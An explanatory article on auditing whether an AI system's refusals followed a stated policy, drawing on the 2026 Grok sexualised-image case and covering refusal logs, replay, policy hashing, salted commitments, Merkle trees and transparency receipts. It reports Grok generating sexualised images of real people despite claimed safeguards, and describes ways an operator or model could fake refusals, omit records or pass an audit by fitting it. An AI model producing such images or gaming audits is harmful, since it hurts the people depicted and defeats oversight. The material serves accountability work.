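# Verifying that an AI system's refusals were made under a stated policy

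## Refusals, policies and the claim an auditor tests

AI systems that serve the public refuse some requests. For example, a chatbot may decline to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and an image generator may decline to undress the person in a photograph. The company or body that runs the system (the operator) normally publishes rules about what it will refuse. When a regulator, a court or a customer asks, the operator may also claim that the system refused certain requests because a particular version of its policy required it. Verifying refusals means having an auditor test that claim, where an auditor is any party that the operator does not control. The methods come from financial auditing and cryptography, but they have only recently been applied to AI refusals. Much of the specific work dates from 2026 and consists of individual drafts and prototypes.

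A refusal usually leaves nothing an outsider can check. Anyone can save, date and count the pictures an image generator posts, but when it declines a request, the user sees a line of text or no answer, and any other record is in the operator's logs. Regulators therefore cannot confirm that an operator enforces its policy. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft proposal for recording refusals in registers of signed statements, points out that this also hurts honest operators, who cannot prove to an auditor that they refused a given request.

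### The Grok images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X, and it posted the results publicly from its own X account. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, classed about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised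 images of children, from which the group extrapolated a total of more than 23,000.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later Musk wrote on X that when users ask Grok for images, it "will refuse to produce anything illegal" (quoted in TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal*).

Most outsiders could test X's claim about Grok's refusals only by asking Grok for pictures. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters did so after X announced new curbs, and Grok still generated sexualised images even when they warned that the subjects did not consent. Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, also tested Grok, and took X and xAI to court. On 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits, categorically rejecting any suggestion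 that Grok could still generate such content. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of an existing person from a single photograph. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes the Amsterdam District Court's view that this raised "reasonable doubt" about the companies' certainty. The court also noted that xAI argued both that Grok could no longer generate child abuse material and that a 100 per cent guarantee was technically impossible. On 26 March it banned Grok-generated sexual deepfakes. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) explains that the companies had described their safeguards but failed to demonstrate that they worked.

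One counterexample was enough to cast doubt on "this cannot happen", but probing of this kind is much weaker at confirming a claim. It shows how the system treats the tester's requests today. It cannot show that a filter refused a particular request in January, or under which rules. It also cannot show how many requests were refused. From the public posts alone, nobody could tell whether Grok's 4.4 million images came from 4.5 million requests or from 40 million.

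Regulators can demand more information than the public can. By early February Ofcom (2026) had sent X legally binding information requests, which a firm must answer accurately and completely or risk a fine. The answers are still the operator's own account, so someone has to test them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open as of 14 October. Relying on firms to be candid voluntarily is a poor substitute for such requests. X has published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X a "low risk item".

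### What does the refusing, and under which policy

A refusal can come from several parts of a system. The model itself may decline, either because its developers trained it to or because of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that precede each user's request. A separate classifier, usually a smaller model, may score the request or the finished output for content such as sexual material and block anything above a threshold. A gateway, ordinary software in front of the model, may apply fixed rules about banned terms, countries or types of account.

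xAI told the Dutch court about more than one such layer. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images*, there were filters that rejected certain classes of sensitive request, and there was a rule that only paying subscribers could generate images through Grok's account on X. A subscription rule can turn a request away without anything having examined what the request asks for. The user often cannot tell which layer decided. In the week after X's mid-January announcement, Conger and colleagues found, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, and a user who gets no answer cannot tell a refusal from a fault.

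The stated policy is the set of rules an operator publishes. X declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, and The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* notes that the companies also pointed to a prohibition in their terms of service. The operative policy consists of whatever actually decides which requests are refused, including rule files, thresholds, system prompts, code, and the weights of models and classifiers (the numbers that training produces). In that same week, Grok's operative policy on X blocked most bikinis but allowed leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and the new restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Nobody could have inferred this from the words "zero tolerance". Even a careful operator will have some gap of this kind, because a page of prose does not settle where a classifier's threshold should lie.

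The operative policy also changes faster than the prose that describes it. X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced restrictions on undressing real people. xAI said that it strengthened the safeguards again on 20 January. The claim "Grok refused this under our policy" therefore has no definite meaning until the operator specifies the policy version, which is one exact state of the operative policy, in force for a known period.

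### The claim in four parts

An operator who says that a policy version required a refusal is making a claim of this form:

D = f(P, R, S)

D is the decision to refuse or comply. P is the policy version, and R is the request, including any attached photograph. S is any other state the decision depended on, and f stands for running P on R in state S.

Suppose R is a photograph of a woman with the words "put her in a bikini", sent to Grok's account on X on 10 January. The rule then in force called for a refusal if the request came from a free account, but not if it came from a paying one. Only S, the account's status, differs between the two cases. Ten days later the paying user faced a different P. The result could differ again in the app, which the new limits did not cover, so S has to include the channel. Musk also said, in the Reuters report carried as Deccan Herald's *Musk says unaware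 of Grok generating explicit images of minors*, that Grok must comply with the laws of any given country or state. If it does, S includes the user's location. An operator that does not record S can always attribute a mismatch to some unrecorded circumstance. For models that choose their words partly at random, S should also include the random draws.

Testing the claim means answering four separate questions:

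1. Did the refusal happen? Someone has to have sent the request, and the system has to have declined it.
2. Does the cited policy yield it? The auditor can run the logged request through the logged policy version again, a procedure called replay, and see whether a refusal comes out.
3. Did that policy actually produce it? The cited version has to have been running at the time, and it has to have made the decision.
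4. Are all decisions in the log, including the requests that the system granted?

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the rest. An operator under investigation could invent ten thousand requests for bikini pictures, run them through its real policy and log the results as refusals of real users, and replay would confirm every refusal. Another operator might log a real refusal and cite a rule that fits it, when the real cause was an undisclosed block on the user's account. A third might record each refusal truthfully but leave out every request it granted, so that its log showed a refusal rate of 100 per cent.

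An auditor can answer all four questions without judging whether the policy is good. A rule that stops bikinis and permits leotards could pass on all of them. Kamimura accepts the same limit for refusal records, which establish that someone claimed a refusal, and when, but not whether refusing was correct. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, was deciding whether the safeguards prevented unlawful images, and an operator could lose on that question even with a flawless log.

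### When a claim is auditable

Musk's sentence about refusing anything illegal would be hard to audit even with access to every xAI log, because it specifies none of the four things required by Zhao's (2026) working definition of an auditable claim. Under that definition, from the October book chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim must specify: the policy and its version; the actions and the period it covers; the records it requires, which must be obtainable and have named writers; and the rule for deciding. The definition adapts what an accountant asks before accepting an assurance engagement, which is whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is obtainable.

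A testable version of the claim might read, "From 15 to 31 January, Grok's account on X refused every request to show a real person in revealing clothing, as version 7 of its image rules required." (The version number is invented.) The operator would then name the records to check, perhaps the gateway's log of requests, the classifier's log of decisions and an outside firm's collection of Grok's posts. It would also agree beforehand that one authenticated post showing a real person in revealing clothing, made in response to such a request, would disprove the claim.

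Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish a violation. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each action conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In Zhao's worked example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditable version of the claim covers emails with attachments sent in March, under a policy requiring prior approval through an authorization server. For one email, the agent logged a click in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, holds no approval. That email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, the firm lost the server's log in a storage migration. The auditor cannot call that a violation, since the lost log may have contained an approval. Zhao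 constructed these records for teaching, ran no agent and has not tested the method.

Contradiction is easier to reach than support, and Zhao proves why. Suppose two possible histories of the same month leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule based only on those records must give both histories the same verdict, so the only verdict that cannot be wrong is "undecidable". The same is true of a log that only the operator writes, whenever the operator could have left out a violation without changing any independent record.

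This rests on a distinction between occurrence and completeness that Zhao takes from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditors. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event was recorded. A company that books a sale it never made fails on occurrence, and one that keeps a debt off its books fails on completeness. To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for outside evidence of it. The test for completeness runs the other way, from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, to the entry in the books.

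Auditing refusals requires more caution than auditing emails. A mail gateway can keep its own record of an email, but a refusal sends nothing onward for anyone else to log. Zhao's proofs also assume that the audited party may omit an action but never records one it did not take. This is a reasonable simplification when entries describe actions an agent might have to answer for. But refusals usually reflect well on the operator, who therefore has a motive to invent some, so an auditor of refusals cannot rely on that assumption.

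### Hashes and digital signatures

Most ways of protecting refusal records use two cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash. Changing even one comma in a policy file produces a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches the original hash. An auditor who noted the hash of a policy file in January can therefore hash the file that the operator hands over in June and check whether the two files are identical. This works only if the operator could not alter the January hash, because an operator who controls both the file and its hash can replace them together. Publishing the hash in advance, as a form of commitment, prevents this.

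A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. Software computes the signature from the private key and the data, in practice usually from a hash of the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these data. Changing a single character makes the check fail, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A signed refusal record is therefore hard for an outsider to forge and hard for the operator to disown. It may still be false, because the operator can sign an invented refusal and put any date on it. An auditor also can't tell from a valid signature whether entries are missing. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the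 same account. A person may have used that account too, so Zhao treats the origin of the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

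## What must be logged to reconstruct a refusal

A signed refusal record can be genuine and still lack what an auditor needs to replay the decision. A replay requires the policy, request and state exactly as they were when the decision was made, and ordinary logs keep much less. *Brain API* (2026) proposes a fuller decision record for AI agents and compares it with the log of an ordinary checker that admits or rejects requests, using six questions an auditor might ask. On average, the log contained enough information to answer two of the questions, while the new record contained enough to answer all six. Three of the log's failures concern choices between alternatives, which a simple checker never makes, so the test somewhat favours the new record. The other failure matters for refusals because nobody could derive the decision again from the log. Even with the new record, an auditor can confirm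 only that the system chose the top-ranked option recorded as passing policy, and must trust the record that the option did pass.

### The inputs to a replay

The operator has to log the full input as the deciding component received it. A request such as "Now do the same with this one" can't be understood without the earlier turns of the conversation and the attached photograph. A model also reads the system prompt, and sometimes text the service has retrieved from documents or the web, and any of these can cause it to refuse. If one is missing, a replay of the request may come out differently and nobody will know why. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft format for recording what AI agents do, cites a specification from the European standards body ETSI that calls for an audit log of changes to system prompts.

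Software may rewrite a request before it reaches the component that decides whether to refuse it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that converts each action an AI agent proposes to a standard form, then permits, defers or denies it. In the paper's sample trace, three versions of one email command become the same string, although they differ in the order of the fields, a stray space and an empty extra field. An auditor who ran the policy directly on the original text would be testing a different input from the one the system evaluated.

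The log has to include a byte-for-byte copy of the policy, because a name like "content-safety-v2" stays the same when somebody edits the file. If the operator keeps thresholds in a separate settings file, the log has to include those too, because an auditor cannot replay a rule like "refuse if the score is too high" without the number.

A classifier's score depends on its weights. If the operator has retrained the classifier and deleted the old weights, a photograph that scored 0.84 in January might score 0.70 in June, and the auditor could not tell whether the classifier really produced the original score. The same problem arises when a model decides what to refuse without a separate classifier.

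Code can also affect whether a request is refused. A new release might shrink images to a different size before scoring them, which can change the score. Code also determines what the system does when part of it fails. Faramesh denies or defers an action if the control layer crashes or times out. An AI service built the same way would refuse harmless requests during an outage, and a replay on a working system would grant them. Unless the log records the fault, the auditor won't be able to explain the refusal by any policy.

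Besides the user's account type, channel and location, outside state includes usage counters and the answers to any lookups the system made. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires the operator to keep only enough of the relevant state to recheck the decision. The operator can save a snapshot for each decision. Alternatively, *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the initial state and an ordered log of later events. Each decision records its position in that log, so an auditor can rebuild the state up to that point. This takes less space, but one missing event can make the rebuilt state wrong for every later decision. Snapshots are not very large either. Fatmi's default test used 64 kilobytes of state, and at that size, snapshots for 4.4 million requests (the number of images Grok posted in nine days) would take about 280 gigabytes.

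The auditor uses the time of the decision to determine which policy version should have been in force, and compares the replay's result with the logged decision.

The log should also name the rule applied, because a replay can produce the same refusal under a different rule, for instance when a request breaks two rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes the specific policy clauses behind the decision in each record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) adds an optional field for whether an outside policy blocked an action or the agent declined by itself. In *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), the agent cites a clause and also writes out its reasoning, for instance that section 3.4 of a policy prohibits combining session data for behavioural profiling. Such an explanation is easy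 to check against the policy, but it is weak evidence of what caused the refusal because the agent wrote it.

### The refusal-events draft

Version 04 of Kamimura's draft (October 2026), which has no known implementation outside Kamimura's own organisation, defines four types of event. The system logs an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. Each registered ATTEMPT should then have exactly one outcome that refers back to it: DENY if the system refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if it failed for a technical reason.

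| Event | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Event type, event ID, time, issuer (the AI system that created the event) | |
| ATTEMPT | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of images and other attachments, session ID, hashed user ID, model ID, policy ID |
| DENY | ID of the ATTEMPT | Risk category, risk score from 0 to 1, reason, whether a human reviewer took part |
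| GENERATE | ID of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
| ERROR | ID of the ATTEMPT | Error code, error message |

The draft requires little that would help someone replay a refusal. A conforming record can consist of two linked events that contain little more than a hash, the word "text", two times and the name of the system. The policy ID is optional, so an operator could fully comply with the draft and have nothing to support the claim that version 7 required the refusal. The draft has no fields for thresholds, code version, account type or a hash of the policy. Kamimura also doesn't specify whether the prompt hash covers the system prompt and earlier turns, or only the user's latest message.

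Kamimura's example records much more than the minimum. An image service receives a request with text and a picture, and refuses it one second later with a risk score of 0.94 in the category for non-consensual intimate imagery. The events identify the model as "img-gen-v4.2.1" and the policy as "content-safety-v2". But an auditor still could not tell what score triggered a refusal under that policy, or whether someone had edited the policy the week before.

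Another problem is that the policy ID is in the ATTEMPT event, which the system writes before it checks anything. The ID therefore shows only which policy the system was set to use. If a new version loads between the ATTEMPT and DENY events, the record will contain the old version's ID. Putting the ID in the DENY event would be safer.

Operators can add their own fields to any event, so the draft permits a replayable record without requiring one. Kamimura's organisation, the VeritasChain Standards Organization, requires more in a companion specification called CAP-SRP (version 1.1, March 2026). As *100 Charges, Zero AI Logs* (2026) describes it, each policy version gets its own event, which records a hash of the policy, its effective date and a timestamp from an outside service. Each refusal then refers to one of these events, although the article's sample code leaves the reference blank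 by default. The hash only lets an auditor recognise the right policy file, so the operator also has to keep the file.

### Keeping prompts without hoarding them

Kamimura has a good reason for logging only a hash of the prompt. Refused requests include some of the worst material people send to an AI system, and a log that kept them all would become a collection of it. Keeping prompts also raises privacy concerns. When someone uploads a photograph of a woman and asks the system to undress her, the photograph is personal data about a person who may never have used the service. Birkholz and colleagues, whose format keeps whole conversations, warn that messages and tool results can contain personal data, and call for controls on who can read the logs.

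An auditor who has only the hash of a prompt cannot recover the prompt unless it is short enough to guess. Without the prompt, the auditor has nothing to give the classifier, so a conforming record cannot support a full replay on its own.

It is unclear whether the draft allows operators to keep the prompt outside the audit log. Version 04 flatly bans storing the original. But its privacy section gives a narrower purpose, to keep harmful content out of the audit log, and storing an encrypted copy elsewhere would be consistent with that. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026), the January version of the draft, told operators to "never store cleartext", which also does not rule out storing an encrypted copy.

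The most practical solution is probably to keep a hash of each prompt in the log and the encrypted prompt in a separate store. When the auditor selects a refusal, the operator decrypts that one prompt and the auditor checks it against the hash. The operator still holds dangerous material, so it matters who has the keys and how long the store keeps the prompts. A draft for legal AI posted at the IETF, the internet standards body, combines tiers of content retention with legal holds, which stop deletion when a court may need the content. Prompts can also leak into the log through minor fields. Farley leaves raw prompts out of signed receipts, but one optional field describes any associated data and may include its first 256 characters. If the operator used that field for image requests, it would often contain the whole prompt.

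Alternatively, the user can supply the prompt, so the operator need not store anything sensitive. The January version of Kamimura's draft defined a "refusal receipt", a token that users could keep as proof that the system had processed and refused their request, but version 04 does not. Relying on users suits complaints about unfair refusals but is a poor basis for a general audit, since people who asked for illegal images are unlikely to come forward. The user must also reproduce the original input byte for byte, and normally has no copy of the system prompt or of any text the service retrieved.

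Crypto-shredding, or deletion by destroying keys, makes encrypted storage easier to defend. The operator encrypts each user's data under a separate key and destroys that key when the data must be deleted. This makes every copy unreadable, including backups, and leaves the hashes in the log unchanged. Kamimura recommends that operators support this. In a related technique, the operator uses one master secret per person to derive the secrets that conceal a receipt's fields. Farley adds the sensible rule that erasing one person's master secret must not affect anyone else's data.

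Once the key is destroyed, an auditor can still verify the record's signature but cannot rerun the request. Kamimura suggests keeping events for at least six months in a basic deployment and at least five years in a high-assurance one. If the operator destroys the prompts after 30 days, most of that log cannot be replayed in full. An operator could also destroy the keys to embarrassing refusals and give privacy as the reason. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the sample while the prompts still exist, and the operator should log when and why it destroyed each key.

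Replaying the prompts on the operator's premises means they never leave. The auditor visits, or supplies software that runs on the operator's machines, and takes away only the results. This seems the right choice for sexual images of children, which an auditor may not be legally allowed to possess. The operator still has to keep the prompts until the replay, and the auditor has to rely on the operator's equipment, which might run different weights or a different policy from the ones the operator names.

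An auditor can check part of a refusal without the prompt. If the record contains the risk score and the threshold, the auditor can confirm for every refusal that the score was high enough. The auditor needs the photograph only to check how it was scored. An operator could therefore give the auditor the scores and thresholds for the whole log, and keep prompts only for a smaller sample that the auditor has chosen.

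### Formats built for replay

Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source program that makes decisions for other software. A service sends it an input, such as "Bob's salary page, read request", and it returns a result based on rules the operator has written. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the record the program can produce for each decision, which includes the input, the result, the time, a decision ID and the revision of the policy bundle (the package of rule files and data). The record can also list the IDs of the rules that applied, if the operator has assigned them, and store what outside lookups returned during the decision. The documentation gives "decision replay" as a purpose of storing the lookup results, since a replay can then reuse the old answers.

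This is much closer to what an auditor needs than Kamimura's minimum record, but ordinary settings can leave records incomplete, altered or missing. If a record is too big to upload, the program drops the stored lookups and retries, so the decisions that relied most on outside data are the most likely to lose it. Operators can erase or overwrite sensitive parts of the input before logging. The record lists the fields they changed, but a replay on the altered input may give a different result. A rate limit can discard whole records when decisions arrive too fast. Operators can also write rules that drop certain decisions. One example in the documentation drops every request that a particular policy allowed, which on an AI service would leave only refusals in the log.

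The revision is only a label. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes it as a string in an optional file, and the one in the sample record decodes to a catalogue name and the number 4071. The operator can sign the bundle to identify the exact policy. ManKier's manual page *opa-sign* shows a signed list with a SHA-256 hash for every rule and data file.

The AI service would usually run the image classifier itself and pass the score to Open Policy Agent as part of the input. An auditor could then use the log to replay the step from score to refusal, but not the step from photograph to score.

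Fatmi's decision record has seven parts: a sequence number, a hash of the proposed action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous record. To replay a decision, the auditor looks up the stored action, policy and state that match these entries. Nobody can recover an action from its hash, so the operator has to run a second store, as it would with encrypted prompts, and Fatmi's claim that replay needs no data beyond the record cannot be right. Fatmi intends the policy entry to identify the exact rules, but in the sample record it is "policies:v12", a label like Open Policy Agent's revision. Replay also leaves out the model's reasoning, so it can show that the control layer would deny the same action again but cannot test a refusal that came from the model.

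| What a replay needs | Kamimura's minimum record | Open Policy Agent | Fatmi's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | Hash of the prompt | Yes, unless the operator masks it | Hash of the action |
| Exact policy and thresholds | No | Revision label | Version label |
| Classifier or model | No | No | No |
| Code version | No | Its own version, in the sample record | No |
| Outside state | No | Whatever is in the input, plus stored lookups | Hash of the state |
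| Time and decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule applied | No | Yes, if rules have IDs | No |

The format from Birkholz and colleagues covers more of what the other three lack. It has places for the full text of a conversation and each tool's results, and it requires the model's name. It was still a draft in February 2026, and it fits coding agents better than image services. It has message types for the user and the assistant but none for the system prompt, so an operator would have to log changes to that prompt as general system events. The code revision it can store is that of the project the agent was editing, so it does not identify the software that decided whether to refuse.

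### An invented record

Suppose an image service refuses requests according to a risk score from its classifier. Version 7 of its policy refuses at a score of 0.80 or more. Version 8, in force from noon, refuses at 0.90 or more. At 12:05 the service refuses a request that scored 0.84 and logs the refusal under version 7. A fairly full record of it might look like this:

| Field | Logged value |
|---|---|
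| ATTEMPT ID | A-1042 |
| DENY ID | D-1042 |
| Issuer | Image service, server 3 |
| Request received | 12:05:01 |
| Decision made | 12:05:02 |
| Hash of the prompt | 8c1f…e07a |
| Hash of the photograph | 51d9…b3c4 |
| Account and channel | Paying, website |
| Code version | Build 311 |
| Classifier | Version 4.2 |
| Risk score | 0.84 |
| Policy version | 7 |
| Hash of the policy file | a41e…90d2 |
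| Threshold | 0.80 |
| Rule applied | No sexualised images of real people |
| Decision | Refuse |

Kamimura's draft has fields for the IDs, issuer, times, hashes of the prompt and photograph, classifier, score and policy version. The operator would have to add the account, code version, policy hash, threshold and exact rule. To allow a full replay, the operator would also have to keep the prompt, the photograph, both policy files, the classifier's weights and the code for build 311.

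The score is high enough for a refusal under version 7 but too low for one under version 8, which had been in force for five minutes. Server 3 may have been slow to load the new policy. Or it may have been running version 8 and refused for some other reason, and the operator cited version 7 because it fitted the score.

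## Fixing policy versions and records with hashes and commitments

The auditor can spot the problem with refusal D-1042 only if both policy files are the ones that existed that day. If the operator could secretly lower version 8's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 afterwards, the discrepancy would disappear. To rule this out, the operator has to fix each policy version before using it, and each record soon after writing it, in a way that outsiders can check.

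### Giving a policy version a fixed identity

A hash depends on exact bytes, and an operator can write the same rule in many ways. These two lines express the same rule:

```
{"action": "refuse", "threshold": 0.80}
{"threshold":0.8,"action":"refuse"}
```

If two servers store the same policy with different spacing, field order or number formats, the hashes will differ, and an auditor who compares them will think there are two policies. The operator therefore needs a canonical form, a set of conventions that turns each policy into exactly one string of bytes. The conventions might put fields in alphabetical order, drop optional spaces and allow only one way to write a number. Alternatively, the operator can treat the exact file as the canonical form, so that even an extra space makes a new version. This is simpler and probably safer, since a faulty conversion could hide a difference that matters.

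The operative policy usually spans several files, so the operator can hash each part separately, put those hashes in a list, and hash the list. The list needs a fixed order and clear boundaries between its items. If an operator joined version numbers without a separator, build 31 with classifier 14 and build 311 with classifier 4 would both become "3114" and have the same hash. Putting each item's length in front of it prevents this.

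Suppose version 8 of a policy is due to take effect at noon. That morning the operator computes the policy file's hash, publishes the hash with the effective time, and gets outside evidence of the date, such as a signed timestamp. From noon, each record of a decision under version 8 includes the hash. An auditor can later check the policy file against both the published hash and the one in the record.

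A version name like "v2" isn't enough to check a refusal against its policy, because the file can change while the name stays the same. If someone raises the threshold in "content-safety-v2" from 0.80 to 0.90, a refusal at a score of 0.84 follows the old file but not the new one, and the operator can hand over whichever file suits them.

An operator could still publish the hashes of ten policies in advance and decide later which one to cite. The published notice should therefore specify which version applies on each channel and from when, so that only one version can apply to any request.

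### Commitments and guessable prompts

Some operators will want to keep parts of the policy secret, because users who know a threshold can try to stay just below it. A commitment lets an operator fix a file without revealing it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define it as the output of a procedure that takes a message m and a random value ρ:

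com = Commit(m; ρ)

A commitment scheme must be binding and hiding. It is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages, which protects the auditor from an operator who wants to swap files. It is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about the message, so the operator's secrets and the users' prompts stay private.

An operator should also commit to a classifier before learning which new requests an auditor will try on it. Luck and colleagues studied a similar case, in which a company commits to a private model and then proves to an auditor that it performs well. They showed that a company that sees the test data before committing can pass with over 99 per cent accuracy, using a model that is less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

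A plain hash is binding, but it doesn't hide contents that someone can guess. Anyone who has the hash can hash candidates until one matches. An outsider who knows everything in a policy file except a two-decimal threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 candidates to try.

Prompts can be almost as easy to guess. A thousand phrasings, 5,000 first names and 100,000 surnames give 500 billion possible requests to undress a named person. A high-end graphics card can compute roughly ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so an attacker could try them all in about 50 seconds. A match would reveal who was named in the request, even though the log contained no prompts.

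Kamimura's draft requires a plain hash of this kind. In its example, the prompt hash matches the hash of "Hello World!", a common test phrase, and the hash for the attached picture matches the hash of "test". Kamimura recognises the risk of guessing and suggests controlling access to events, limiting the query rate and keeping events for a limited time, but none of these measures helps once someone has copied the log.

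The random value in the definition, usually called a salt, solves the problem. For each prompt, the operator generates a new salt of, say, 128 random bits and logs the hash of the salt followed by the prompt. An attacker who guesses the prompt cannot confirm the guess without the salt. Trying every salt for one candidate prompt, at ten billion a second, would take about 10²¹ years. When an auditor selects a refusal, the operator reveals the prompt and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

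The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store salts next to password hashes, but an operator who stored salts next to prompt hashes would allow the 50-second attack again, one record at a time. The natural place for the salt is the separate encrypted store that holds the prompt. Kamimura's draft has no field for a salt, and adding a salted commitment as an extra field would not help while the draft still requires the plain hash.

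Salts also matter for deletion. If an operator destroys a prompt's encryption key but leaves an unsalted hash in the log, anyone with the log can still test guesses at the prompt. Destroying the salt along with the key prevents this, but the operator can then never open the commitment, and an auditor may be unable to tell an accidental loss from a refusal to cooperate. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same difficulty with a public log of people's encryption keys. The log stores only hashes of the keys, so the server has to save each original key first. If the server lost a key, outsiders could not tell the loss from an attempt to hide a malicious key.

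### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Signing or hashing records one at a time does not reveal whether any have been left out of the collection. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft posted at the IETF in August, that someone who receives a set of signed records cannot tell a complete archive from a selective one.

One remedy is a hash chain, in which each link covers a record and the link before it:

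cₙ = H(recordₙ, cₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and the latest link is called the head. Because the head depends on every earlier record, an auditor who noted the head after record 1,000 can detect any later edit to record 3. The auditor can also detect whether somebody inserted a refusal among those records, swapped two, or removed one from the middle. Detecting records missing from the end requires other checks. If only the operator has the head, the operator can change record 3 and recompute every later link, which takes seconds even for a million records.

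Chains are also slow to check. To show that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records, the operator has to supply a hash for each of the 999,997 records after it. A Merkle tree needs far fewer, because it combines hashes in pairs. With eight records it looks like this:

```
                     root
                /            \
           h1-4                h5-8
          /    \              /    \
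      h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight records. Each value above it is the hash of the two values below. Suppose D-1042 is the third record and the auditor already has the root from a source the operator cannot change. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor then does the following:

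1. Hash the record to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
3. Hash h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8, and compare the result with the root.

If somebody has changed the risk score from 0.84 to 0.94 since the operator published the root, the last step fails. The auditor does not need to see the other seven records, which may concern other people. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one record among a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

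*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies this kind of tree for public logs of website certificates. It puts one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added records to a log. Suppose the auditor saved the root on Monday, when the log held four records, and the log now holds eight. Monday's root was h1-4, so the operator only has to supply h5-8. The auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with today's root. If the operator has changed record 2 since Monday, the operator cannot feasibly find a value of h5-8 that makes the two match. For a log that now holds a million records, a proof from any earlier root needs at most 21 hashes.

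The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records and usually the time, producing a signed log head that can be used as evidence. If two signed heads have the same number of records but different roots, the operator kept two versions of the log, unless somebody stole the signing key.

In Mih's design, the operator keeps the records and sends only signed heads to outsiders. Each head includes the size and commitment from the previous one, and the operator must declare a maximum interval between heads, so outsiders can notice if one is missing. The heads also limit backdating. If an outside party receives one every hour, the operator cannot write a refusal record on Tuesday and fit it into Monday's log, but could still invent a record before sending the next head.

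### Receipts and outside timestamps

An operator can also have someone else keep the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general way to do this, called SCITT. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its scope is limited to software supply chains for simplicity, but the method works for any signed statement, and Kamimura applies it to refusals.

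The operator signs a statement, such as a refusal record or the hash of a new policy version, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, specifies that a receipt for a Merkle tree contains the size of the log, the statement's position, the hashes needed to compute the root, and the service's signature on that root. The example receipt in the SCITT architecture is for the last entry in a log of eight, so it has three hashes, like the proof for D-1042.

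To check a receipt, the auditor computes the root from the statement and the hashes, then checks the service's signature on that root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt. Software then has to compute it, and cannot accept a valid signature on a root unrelated to the statement.

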